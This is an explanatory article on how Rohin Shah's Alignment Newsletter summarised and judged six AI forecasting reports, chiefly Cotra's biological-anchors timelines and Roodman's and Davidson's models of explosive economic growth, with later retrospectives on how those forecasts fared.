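# Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter assessments of major AI forecasting reports

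## The newsletter and the forecasting reports it judged

The *Alignment Newsletter* was an email publication about AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Rohin Shah started it in 2018, when he was a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. In 2020 and 2021 it covered six reports on the future of AI, five from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, and one from AI Impacts, a small research group. Together, the reports estimate when very capable AI might arrive, how fast the world economy might then grow, whether progress might come in sudden jumps, and how likely a catastrophe is. The newsletter summarized each of these long, technical reports in a few paragraphs (a whole issue in one case), usually followed by a personal opinion.

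### From an internal email to issue 173

The newsletter grew out of a CHAI seminar, when someone proposed that the members take turns collecting new papers for each other. Shah was already doing this for himself and offered to do it for everyone. In his *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), he recalls testing the format inside CHAI for a little under two months. The first public issue went out on 9 April 2018 to Shah and one test recipient.

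A year later the newsletter had 889 subscribers, which puzzled Shah, because he put the number of researchers in AI safety and strategy at 100 to 200. He drew 25 names at random from the list to find out who the others were, but mostly could not work out why the people he didn't already know had signed up. By the three-year mark, in April 2021, the list had grown to 2,443. About 39% of recipients opened a typical issue and 4% clicked on a link. Both shares were down from 2019, but the number of people opening each email had risen from about 450 to about 950. Others read the newsletter on the web forums where Shah also posted it.

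Each issue of the newsletter took Shah about 15 hours in the first year, and two other researchers, Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks, began contributing summaries in 2018. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) reported eight active summarisers by September 2019, all with the option of being paid. In April 2021 nine people besides Shah could in theory contribute, but more than half had stopped and the rest wrote summaries only occasionally. The newsletter covered the first four of the six forecasting reports while outside contributors were still fairly active, and the last two after Shah had gone back to writing most of it himself.

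Issue 173, from July 2022, was the last. In issue 172, which the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* released on 5 July 2022, Shah apologised for the long gap before it, explained that he had been busy and somewhat tired of the work, and said he meant to resume without promising a weekly schedule. Issue 173 followed about two weeks later with summaries of several DeepMind papers and a list of job openings, but did not say that the newsletter was ending. Shah's index of the *Alignment Newsletter* (2018) ends with issue 173, which was still the newest episode in the podcast feed in 2026.

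By spring 2021 Shah worked at DeepMind, and the newsletter carried a notice that its views were his and not his employer's. In 2026 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours introduced him on its podcast as head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual work). That later title should not add weight to what he wrote in 2020, when he was a young researcher who read widely and whose views on alignment had, by his own account, settled only in about 2019.

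### Summary first, then opinion

An item in the newsletter opened with the work's title, its author, and a tag naming the summariser. The summary came next, usually followed by a separate paragraph headed with a contributor's name, such as "Rohin's opinion" or "Asya's opinion". Some items had two opinion paragraphs.

Shah explained how he divided summary from opinion in issue 149, in spring 2021. Summaries were for claims the original authors would agree with. He generally left out claims he thought were mistaken unless they were central to the work. When he included such a claim, he usually put his disagreement in the opinion, but he might skip it if he had made the same objection in an earlier issue or if explaining it would take too long. He often let authors comment on a draft. So a forecast in one of Shah's summaries belongs to the report's author, and the absence of an objection in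 the opinion is only weak evidence that Shah agreed.

In the 2019 *One Year Retrospective*, Shah explained that he wrote strong criticism into a private version of the newsletter for CHAI and removed it before publication. He did not want to alienate people, he worried that a publication read by most of the field could spread a mistaken verdict, and he expected his harsher judgements to be wrong. When a paper left him with a negative impression, he thought there was about a 90% chance that talking with its author would improve his opinion. He neither repeated nor withdrew this policy when he described his editorial practice two years later. A mild reservation in the public newsletter may therefore reflect a stronger private one, and both praise and the absence of criticism are hard to interpret.

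Readers seem to have valued the summaries somewhat more than the opinions. In Shah's April 2021 survey, which drew 66 responses, ordinary summaries averaged 4.27 on a five-point scale and opinions averaged 3.95. Single-topic issues came last at 3.88, which surprised Shah because people had told him unprompted that they liked those best. He decided to write fewer of them but said he would still do one for a work like Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines, which had filled issue 121.

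### Why a grantmaker wanted forecasts

AI Impacts mainly did forecasting, and describes its purpose as "answering decision-relevant questions about the future of artificial intelligence". Open Philanthropy mainly gave money away, including to research on risks from AI, and it was interested in when powerful AI would arrive because the timing affected what it should fund. For example, a foundation might have to choose between funding PhD students and funding established researchers to test safety methods on today's systems. A student who starts now may need ten years to become an independent scientist, so funding one is a good investment if powerful AI is forty years off but a poor one if it is eight years off. Open Philanthropy faced this kind of choice in autumn 2020, when it was taking applications for the fourth cohort of its AI fellowship.

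Asya Bergal, who wrote for the newsletter, made the same point about the field as a whole in a talk that Shah summarised in issue 105. She suggested that researchers might change their strategy a good deal if they became convinced that the chance of AGI within twenty years was below 5%. They might put more effort into recruiting and theoretical work, and less into experiments on current systems.

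A funder needs to know more than the date. If AI abilities can jump suddenly, there may be little warning and little chance to learn from weaker systems, which makes early preparation more valuable. For this reason, Grace (2020), in the AI Impacts report *Discontinuous progress in history*, searched the history of other technologies for abrupt jumps to judge how likely one is in AI and what would follow from it. A funder also needs to know the size of the economic effect and the probability that things go badly, in order to compare AI with the other causes it could support.

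### Four terms

*Transformative AI* (TAI) means AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Because the definition refers only to effects, a single system with human-like general intelligence could qualify, but so could a large collection of narrower systems that together changed the economy as much. TAI and AGI are therefore not interchangeable, although forecasters often discuss them together.

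*Timelines*, in this literature, are probability distributions over the year in which some level of AI arrives. Someone whose timelines put 10% on transformative AI (TAI) by 2030 and 50% by 2050 thinks TAI is as likely to arrive by 2050 as to arrive later or never, which is not the same as predicting it for 2050. Two people with the same median year can still disagree sharply about the next ten years, which may matter most to a grantmaker.

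A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. The number of FLOP measures the amount of computation, while *FLOP/s*, the number of operations per second, measures speed. The two are easy to confuse because some writers use "flops" for both.

*Training compute* is the total FLOP spent on training a model, that is, on adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. It excludes the cost of using the model afterwards. Take the V100, a chip made by Nvidia that was in wide use when these reports came out. It can perform up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or a hundred trillion operations a second. A thousand of them working at full speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would perform

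1,000 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 million ≈ 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

That total is the training compute. Real training runs get less out of each chip, so the true figure would be lower. If the finished model needed, say, 10¹² FLOP to write each word, it could write about 860 billion words before it had used as much compute as its training did. An estimate of the brain's speed in FLOP/s bears directly on how much computing power it might take to *run* a system as capable as a person, but a forecaster needs further assumptions to estimate the compute needed to *train* one.

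### The six reports

After Grace's study of technological jumps, the newsletter covered David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a statistical analysis of economic growth since 10,000 BCE. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) provided one input to Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), which the newsletter covered three issues later. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) also examined economic growth, and Carlsmith wrote a second report (2021) on existential risk from power-seeking AI systems.

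| Issue | Report | Question | Summary by | Opinion by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | Grace, for AI Impacts | How often has a technology jumped far ahead of its earlier trend? | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| 105 | Roodman | What does the long record of world economic output suggest about future growth? | Nicholas Joseph | Joseph and Shah |
| 118 | Carlsmith, on the brain | How many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any mental task that a human brain can? | Asya Bergal | Bergal |
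| 121 | Cotra | When will someone be able to afford the training compute for TAI? | Shah | Shah |
| 154 | Davidson | Could AI push growth in gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, above 30% a year? | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| 170 | Carlsmith, on power-seeking | How likely is a catastrophe caused by AI systems that seek power in ways their designers did not intend? | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

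The last two columns are included because readers could easily credit Shah with everything. His index lists him as posting every issue, including issue 105, where Joseph wrote the summary and the first of the two opinions on Roodman, and issue 118, where Bergal covered Carlsmith's brain report alone. Only the tags on individual items can therefore show who wrote those on Grace, on Davidson and on Carlsmith's second report. Bergal liked the brain report and found no estimate in it to dispute, but her judgement is not evidence of Shah's.

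### How much weight an opinion can bear

The opinions are much shorter than the reports. Shah's opinion on Roodman is four sentences long, one of which refers readers to another post. Bergal worked from Carlsmith's blog post summarizing his findings, and told readers she had not yet finished the full report. Neither opinion is close to a referee's check of the data or calculations, and Shah warned readers in 2021 not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work. He chose items partly by how well they fitted his own understanding of alignment, and partly by whether other alignment researchers would find them useful. Both criteria make it more likely that he covered work he was already sympathetic to.

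Shah's expertise also varies across the six reports. He trained in machine learning, which is closely relevant to Cotra's report because it depends on how much computation a neural network needs to learn. His training helps less with Roodman's statistics or with theories of economic growth, to which he responds as an intelligent outsider.

Shah's quick reactions could contain mistakes even in his own field. Commenting on Bergal's talk in issue 105, he wrote that claims that neural networks can never do some particular thing are almost always false, because recurrent networks (which feed their output back into themselves) are Turing-complete, meaning they can in principle carry out any computation. A reader replied that this isn't true of networks whose numbers have a finite number of bits, as they do in every real computer. The reader shared Shah's general intuition, and Shah's conclusion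 about timelines probably still holds, but reviewers would normally catch this kind of error before a journal article was published. In the newsletter's first year, Shah received a comment on its content perhaps once every three or four weeks, and he suspected that he knew of so few mistakes mainly because nobody was telling him about them.

Shah's opinions record how an informed reader responded to each argument before the longer replies had accumulated. They can show which step he accepted readily, which one he thought the argument relied on too heavily, and, where he had space, which number he would have changed. He occasionally returned to a report, as in issue 173, where he asked how new DeepMind results on the best balance between a model's size and its training data should affect Cotra's forecast. He found that even the direction of the change was unclear.

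Shah's assessments are poor evidence of what the field believed. In issue 118 he mentioned that other people's estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI ran from below 1% to 80%, even among those who had thought about it a lot. Later agreement with him is not independent support either, because so many of the people who might have agreed subscribed to the newsletter. In 2019 Shah himself worried that researchers might all adopt a belief because they had read it in the newsletter, and then grow more confident on finding that their colleagues held it too. He thought this risk was small for any single idea, because each issue contained so many, but larger for the few big ideas he repeated often.

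## Biological anchors: the compute model and Shah's four changes

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone would be able and willing to pay for the training run that produces transformative AI. She assumed that a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters) would probably be transformative if running it took about as much computation as a human brain performs. For each future year, she estimated how much training compute such a network would need, which falls as algorithms improve, and how much the biggest spender could buy, which rises as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. The chance that someone could afford the run by a given year is the chance that the compute needed has fallen below the amount the biggest spender could buy. Shah took his figures in issue 121 of the Alignment Newsletter from a draft that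 Cotra was still revising.

### From the brain to a training run

Cotra drew on a report by her colleague Carlsmith for the brain's speed. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. Adding up the signalling and learning that neurons do gave him 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the estimate he took most seriously. Scaling up from parts of the brain that computers can already imitate gave widely varying results, and models of the retina alone implied 10¹² to 10²⁰ for the whole brain. The brain's energy budget, combined with the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit, set a ceiling of about 7 × 10²¹. A comparison of communication bandwidth, which he had not vetted, pointed to between 10¹⁴ and 3 × 10¹⁷. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there was less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹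 would be needed.

In issue 118 of the Alignment Newsletter, Bergal found Carlsmith's reasoning "extremely legible and transparent". She had some connection to the work, as Carlsmith thanks her in the acknowledgements for sharing research on the energy limit. Carlsmith was more guarded. He suspected that his choice of experts leaned towards low figures, and he stressed that a budget that is probably *enough* is not the minimum needed or the brain's "equivalent" in FLOP/s.

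Cotra's median estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but a machine might need more or less than that, depending on how today's engineering compares with evolution's. A forecaster in 1980 would have reached the same estimate for the brain, so applying it directly to machines would ignore forty years of better algorithms. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, had compared human-made devices with their natural counterparts and found them 100 to 1,000 times worse on energy use. Cotra also compared AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, with a bee, whose brain does about as much computation, and thought it reasonable to call them equally sophisticated. On the other hand, a transformative system might need less computation because it could skip many skills that our ancestors needed. She multiplied her brain estimate by ten, to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and widened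 the uncertainty a great deal, acknowledging that this adjustment was a guess.

The rest is mostly multiplication. If the network runs through its calculation 0.1 to 10 times a second, and each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP each time, 10¹⁶ FLOP/s implies between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Cotra took a median of 3 × 10¹⁴. Larger networks need more training examples, and she assumed that the number of examples grows as the number of parameters raised to the power 0.8, a compromise between theory (which suggests 1) and experiments that gave anything from 0.37 to 1.39. That comes to about 10¹³ examples. At roughly one run-through per second of experience, and with H for the number of seconds in each example:

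10¹⁶ × 10¹³ × H = 10²⁹ × H FLOP.

Cotra's own distribution centres on 10³⁰ × H. Shah suspected that the gap arose because she combined whole distributions while he was multiplying medians.

H is the *effective horizon*, the number of subjective seconds of experience a model needs to get one meaningful piece of feedback. It is the most uncertain quantity in the calculation. Predicting the next word of a text gives feedback about once a second, while learning to do scientific research, or rerunning evolution, might require up to 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years) for each piece of feedback.

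### Six anchors and a median of 2052

Cotra split the horizon into three ranges and treated each as a separate path to transformative AI. She added three anchors that skip part of the calculation. For the genome anchor, she kept the scaling rule but gave the network only 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, matching the amount of information in the human genome, and a horizon of 1 to 32 years. The lifetime anchor is the computation one brain performs in its first 32 years, which at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s comes to 10²⁴ FLOP, only ten times what AlphaStar took to train. The evolution anchor is the computation performed by all animal brains over the course of evolution. She weighted each path by the probability that it requires the least computation of those that work.

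| Path | Training compute with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Cotra's weight | Shah's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10³⁰ to 10³³ | 20% | 30% |
| Medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 10³³ to 10³⁶ | 30% | 40% |
| Long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ | 15% | 10% |
| Genome | slightly above short horizon | 10% | 0% |
| Lifetime | 10²⁴, before an upward adjustment | 5% | not stated |
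| Evolution | about 10⁴¹ | 10% | not stated |
| None of these | – | 10% | not stated |

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight because it implies that transformative AI was already possible in 2020, or very close to possible. She thought this was hard to reconcile with how little money neural networks were making at the time.

She spent much less effort on what a buyer could afford. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, and that the price of a FLOP would halve every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest single run would rise from a few million dollars in 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, then double about every two years, reaching the low hundreds of billions by 2040. She based the ceiling on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, supposing that a government might spend 1% of GDP a year for five years. If a fifth of that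 went to the final run, the largest possible run would cost 1% of one year's GDP in the largest economy.

The result was a 10% chance of an affordable training run by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to figures Scott Alexander (2022) quotes in *Biological Anchors*. Transformative AI (TAI) could arrive later than that if data ran short or research stalled, or earlier if someone found a cheaper route or built a system that was superhuman at only a few things but still transformative. Cotra judged that these considerations roughly cancelled out and rounded her median for TAI to 2050. She considered medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible.

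Shah "really liked" the report. He put his own numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet and adopted the resulting curve, with a few modifications, as his timeline. His median was about 2055. He said he rarely found a quantitative model convincing enough to use its output almost unedited.

### The genome and the horizons

Shah gave the genome anchor no weight. He doubted that researchers would find a kind of network that needs so few parameters, and even if they did, he saw no reason to expect the scaling rule for ordinary networks to apply to it. Cotra had offered another interpretation, in which the genome limits how many examples it took for long-horizon behaviour to evolve. Shah took that as weak evidence about the horizon weights.

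He then moved weight towards shorter horizons, to 30%, 40% and 10%. Cotra had already given reasons why the long range might be too pessimistic, and Shah added one. Suppose a scientist takes a year to produce the equivalent of one training example. At 40 hours a week, that is about 2,000 working hours, or 7 × 10⁶ seconds, which is near the bottom of a range that runs to 10⁹. He considered even a year a heavy overestimate. The argument is good, but it assumes that researchers can train directly on tasks like science and don't first have to recreate something like evolution's search for the ability to learn.

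Shah's stated weights for the three horizons add up to 80%, and Cotra's lifetime, evolution and "none of these" weights add another 25%, for a total of 105%. He must have cut at least one of hers, but he did not mention which.

Shah took ten points from the genome anchor and added ten to short horizons. Neither change affects the date much, because the two anchors imply nearly the same amount of compute. Alexander reports in his 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, that deleting every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's estimates.

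Alexander also argues that the short horizon has been ruled out, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds or hours and are still not AGI. That seems premature, because the length of task a system can complete is not the same as the length of experience behind each piece of training feedback, and nobody has trained a model on the scale that Cotra's short-horizon path calls for. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from early 2025, took somewhat more than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026). Five years of threefold annual gains in algorithms would make that worth about 2 × 10²⁸ in 2020 terms, still well short of the 10³⁰ that path requires. Systems that learned mostly by predicting the next word now handle tasks lasting hours, which if anything supports Shah's shift towards short horizons.

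### A billion dollars by 2025

Shah thought Cotra's spending forecasts were closer to upper bounds than predictions. He assumed that a whole project costs ten times as much as its final training run, so a $1 billion run in 2025 meant a $10 billion project. That was about 40% of Google's yearly research and development budget of $26 billion. Spread over a four-year project, it was 10% of that budget and 2% of Google's total spending. He would not rule it out, but it seemed "remarkably high" for something only five years away.

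GPT-4.5 allows a rough check of Shah's view that $1 billion was on the high side. AlphaStar's training took 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million, or 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. On Cotra's price trend, a dollar would buy four times as much compute in 2025, so $1 billion would buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-4.5's training, at just over 10²⁶ FLOP, would cost a little over $250 million. That is a minimum for one company's model, and another company may have spent more, but it fits Shah's view.

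His reason for thinking so now looks weak. According to Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026), AI companies had combined annual revenues in the tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2025 and were building individual data centers that cost comparable amounts. Each data center serves many runs and customers, but companies that build them would not balk at a $10 billion project. Alexander also finds that Cotra got the growth rate of spending about right. Shah may have been right about the 2025 figure but underestimated what companies would pay.

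### Delay from alignment and backlash

Shah's last change allowed for the delay between being able to afford a training run and having transformative AI. He argued that a developer has to make the system aligned, robust and reliable, "at least if you want to deploy it and get ...". The public might also turn against such systems and delay their deployment. He expected these problems to be easier in future than in 2020, partly because the models would be more capable. Even so, this change alone would have moved his median from 2050 to 2055 or 2060.

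A commenter under the issue disputed the link between alignment and profit. The commenter argued that a system could make money by pursuing its training signal, or merely behaving as though it did, wherever that signal tracks revenue and mistakes do little damage. A trading firm, for example, can cap how much of its fund an AI controls. Someone replied that this is true of today's systems but irrelevant to transformative ones, whose potential for harm is almost certainly not limited. A trading algorithm, they said, would not change the world as much as the industrial revolution did unless it were a near-omniscient superintelligence that its makers had badly misjudged, and they thought both conditions unlikely. The commenter answered that, short of a catastrophe, research that ignores safety might never stop looking profitable to the trading firm.

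That last point seriously weakens Shah's argument for delay. Alignment problems slow a company down only if it notices them and they cost it money. Since 2020, companies have sold AI systems that are not fully reliable on a very large scale, and the flaws have not held back investment. None of those systems was transformative in Cotra's sense, so alignment problems could still delay the systems Shah had in mind.

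More weight on short horizons pulls the date earlier, so his later median must come from the lower spending and the added delay.

### Yudkowsky's objection to the whole method

Shah adjusted the model's inputs, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, rejected the method outright. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is a series of imaginary dialogues with forecasters, beginning with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second, predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed around 2010, and expected human-level AI to follow. He was nearly right about the computers, which got there in 2008.

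Yudkowsky argued that the date of AGI's arrival depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available computing power, but they have hardly any idea how much a mind requires. He thought the brain could not supply that figure, because a machine would use computation in a completely different way. He compared using the brain's computation to forecasting AGI from the brain's power consumption of about 20 watts, which nobody does. He did not accept Cotra's 10¹⁶ FLOP/s as "a valid anchor", even as the middle of a wide distribution. He also pointed out that her median was exactly thirty years away, which matches "Platt's law" (named after the writer Charles Platt), the claim that forecasts always put AI thirty years ahead.

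He also objected to the algorithmic progress figure. If compute needs halve every two to three years, methods became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so researchers should be able to reproduce any AI result of 2021 with 2006 techniques and 50 times as much computing power. He thought this was absurd, because new ideas make things possible that the old ones could not do with any realistic amount of computing power.

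Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, had already defended a more modest use of the model in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he argued that much of Yudkowsky's critique was aimed at assumptions the report does not make, and that the comparison with Moravec and Platt's law did little to undermine the report. This is a fair defence of Cotra, who gave wide ranges, but a weaker one of anyone who took the median as their own forecast, as Shah very nearly did.

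The dispute resumed in December 2025, when Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, accused the funder of having relied on bad timelines. A former CHAI researcher, possibly Shah, found the critique unconvincing and replied that biological anchors were the "worst form of timelines prediction, except all those other approaches". The researcher mainly argued that this style of reasoning had more or less worked on a few cases with known answers, which were comparisons like Christiano's between natural and human-made devices. The researcher admitted that the support was thin, an eight-page document with a choice of measures that would be hard to replicate. They asked for comparisons of more devices and a check on whether the gap looked the same for the technology of 1950 or 2000. As far as the thread shows, nobody had done either.

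Events have partly supported both sides. Yudkowsky guessed that the GPT design, scaled up with the training methods of the time, would level off at about GPT-4's abilities. Models have gone far beyond that, but developers also added reinforcement learning and let models compute for longer before answering. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* treats this extra thinking time as the kind of shift Yudkowsky had predicted. A commenter there objects that thinking time soon costs more than hiring people, so it changes the long-run trend very little. Alexander mostly sides with Cotra because progress has stayed smooth and has followed compute, but he says Yudkowsky was right that her dates were too late.

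### Chinchilla

The DeepMind result that Shah considered in issue 173 came from a language model called Chinchilla. DeepMind trained it with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data, and it did better on a wide range of tests. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data. Earlier work had suggested that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times the data. The DeepMind researchers found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times.

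Shah wrote that someone who extrapolates trends in what AI can do should shorten their timelines, because the same compute now produces a more capable model. Cotra's model instead starts from a fixed number of parameters based on the brain. Under the new rule, a model of Gopher's full size would need sixteen times Gopher's data. If a forecaster keeps the 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters and changes only the data requirement, the training run needs more compute and the forecast date moves later. The forecaster could also decide that a smaller network would be enough, but Shah did not think the result changed the reasoning behind the size very much, so he thought longer timelines might be the right conclusion.

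One reader drew the opposite lesson. If language models had been too large for their data, perhaps brains are too, and a much smaller network could match a person. Someone replied that the brain may instead learn more from each example.

Shah's puzzle shows that a discovery that made AI cheaper could lead the model to forecast a later date. But Cotra's allowance for algorithmic progress covers such discoveries. Anyone who raises the data requirement because of Chinchilla should also raise that allowance, which turned out to be the number that mattered most.

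### The number nobody changed

None of Shah's four changes changed the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had warned readers that she had "spent the least time" on this component of the model's four main ones. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She slowed the rate to every two to three years, an efficiency gain of about 30% a year, because nobody could yet optimise directly for a transformative task. Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025, which Alexander takes from a 2025 review by John Crox, show efficiency tripling every year, so the compute needed halves in under eight months.

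Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant effective compute (actual compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra's assumptions implied 3.6-fold. Over five years, the difference compounds to a factor of about 230.

The former CHAI researcher who answered Yudkowsky in 2025 instead thought the original timelines were too long mainly because Cotra had left out how AI speeds up AI research before it becomes transformative. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added that effect in 2023, and the median moved from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's measurements into Davidson's version, the median moved to 2030. The measured growth rates therefore account for at least as much of the shift as the missing feedback, so the researcher's explanation is incomplete. Shah also missed the problem in his issue 121 review, where he repeated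 Cotra's halving time without comment while arguing for slower spending and extra delay.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* had raised a related objection that several key parameters were single guesses with no uncertainty attached, so the spread around 2052 was too narrow. A wider range for algorithmic progress would have put more probability on the early dates that now look likely.

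Cotra shortened her timelines sooner than most forecasters. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) wrote that in 2020 she had put about 15% on transformative AI by 2036, with a median near 2050. By 2022 her median was 2040. Forecasters who still use her framework have kept effective compute but largely dropped the biological anchors. For instance, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates the compute required for an AI that can replace a company's programmers by extrapolating from the length of coding tasks that current systems can complete.

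## Economic growth models: Roodman and Davidson

Cotra gave about even odds that by 2050 AI would be changing the world as much as the industrial revolution did. If economists had strong reasons to expect the economy to grow about 3% a year until 2100, she would almost certainly be wrong. Her Open Philanthropy colleagues David Roodman and Tom Davidson looked for such reasons. Roodman studied the long record of economic growth, and Davidson asked what theories of growth imply if AI can do people's work.

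### Roodman's curve

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, showed that the time the world economy takes to double has shortened over the long run, whereas under exponential growth it would have stayed constant. His estimates of gross world product (GWP) begin in 10,000 BCE, when perhaps 4 million people lived on the equivalent of $400 a year each, and end in 2019 at $74 trillion, both in 1990 dollars. The earliest doublings took thousands of years, and the latest took 19.

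A short equation describes this pattern. If Y is GWP, and a and B are constants,

growth rate of Y = a × Y^B.

With B at zero, the growth rate never changes and growth is exponential. With B above zero, every doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so the next doubling takes less time. Suppose B is 0.5, which makes that factor 1.41, and the next doubling takes 20 years. The one after it takes 14 years, then 10, then 7, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time:

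20 + 14.1 + 10 + 7.1 + 5 + … = 20 ÷ (1 − 0.707) ≈ 68 years.

After 66 years, output has doubled ten times and is about a thousand times larger. All the remaining doublings happen in the last two years.

Roodman's fitted curve reaches infinity in 2047. GWP on the curve is $500 trillion ten years earlier and $30.7 quadrillion, or 61 times as much, one year earlier. Those figures imply that B is about 0.56, so each doubling of GWP raises the growth rate by nearly half.

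Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had already fitted a curve of this kind to world population in 1960. They announced, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Instead, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then halved.

Roodman's curve also overestimates recent growth. It has GWP growing at 1.79 divided by the number of years left, which is 6.4% a year in 2019 and 8.5% in 2026. At those rates, output would rise by about two-thirds over the seven years. At roughly the actual rate of 3% a year, it would rise by less than a quarter.

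### What the randomness adds

A smooth curve leaves out plagues, wars and lucky inventions, so Roodman added random shocks. He used mathematics related to the formulas for pricing stock options. In his model a shock has lasting effects, because a larger economy also grows faster. He simulated twenty alternative histories starting in 10,000 BCE. In one, growth exploded by 3000 BCE, while in others it had not exploded by 5000 CE.

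Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable, but it barely helped. Starting from 2019, the model gives a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance that output never explodes. The median year for the explosion is still 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. Those figures allow for random shocks and for errors in estimating the constants, but they assume the equation itself is right, so they aren't real-world odds.

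Roodman also tested the equation. For a series of dates, he fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated many paths forward and checked where the true figure fell among them. If the model were right, the true figures would be spread evenly across the percentiles. But the 1820 figure was at the 95th percentile, and those for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. The four figures since 1990 were all low, and Nicholas Joseph put them at around the 25th percentile in his summary for issue 105 of the newsletter. Growth during the industrial revolution was faster than the model predicted, and recent growth has been slower and steadier than it predicted.

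### Plausible, but which trend?

Roodman supported his model with economic theory as well as a good fit to the data. In the standard growth models that Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, an economy reinvests part of its output in machines and skills, while technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates set outside the model. These fixed rates lead to steady growth. When Roodman let output feed back into technology and the workforce too, growth sped up.

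His example starts with one unit of every input and one unit of output. In the first generation, reinvestment doubles the workers, machines and skills, which doubles output. Technology also doubles, so output doubles again, to 4. There is now four times as much to reinvest, which raises each input from 2 units to 6. Tripling both the ordinary inputs and technology multiplies output by nine, to 36. One more round raises it to 1,764.

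In issue 105, Shah thought explosive growth was plausible, even though it sounds crazy at first. He did not expect output to become infinite, because growth must hit some limit, but he thought that limit could be far beyond anything reached so far. Roodman agreed that output would stay finite, because real innovations take time to spread. When he added natural resources to his model, the simulated explosion used them up and turned into a collapse. He concluded that the human economy is unstable and might collapse as well as grow explosively, a risk that Shah's short comment does not mention.

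Joseph was less sure what to conclude. The accelerating curve fits the whole record, but an exponential fits the last 70 years quite well, and he couldn't tell which trend, if either, should guide a forecast. He found the theory more convincing than the curve, and wanted to know how much of the world's output goes back into improving technology. His response was the more useful one, because the choice of trend depends on what caused the acceleration and whether that cause still operates.

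### Why the acceleration stopped

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, took up that question. Models like Roodman's assume that more output produces more people. That assumption was reasonable when most families lived close to subsistence, because better farming fed more people, who had more ideas, which improved farming again. But from about 1880, people in the richest countries had fewer children as their incomes rose. Extra output then made people richer instead of more numerous, which ended this feedback loop. Income per person in the leading economies has since grown at about 2% a year, with no sign of speeding up.

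If this is right, it explains the slow growth since 1990. Roodman's equation describes an economy in which higher output raises population, which no longer happens. Davidson reports that the model's median date for the first year of growth above 30% is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. He would trust such a forecast only if something restored the feedback loop.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who reviewed a draft of Davidson's report, also doubts the story about growth before 1900. By Davidson's account, Garfinkel thinks the growth rate may have risen in one slow step around the industrial revolution, probably with an earlier step when farming began. He argues that new ideas were not the main driver of growth before the industrial revolution. On this view, the growth rate changed in a few separate steps, so there is no long acceleration to extrapolate.

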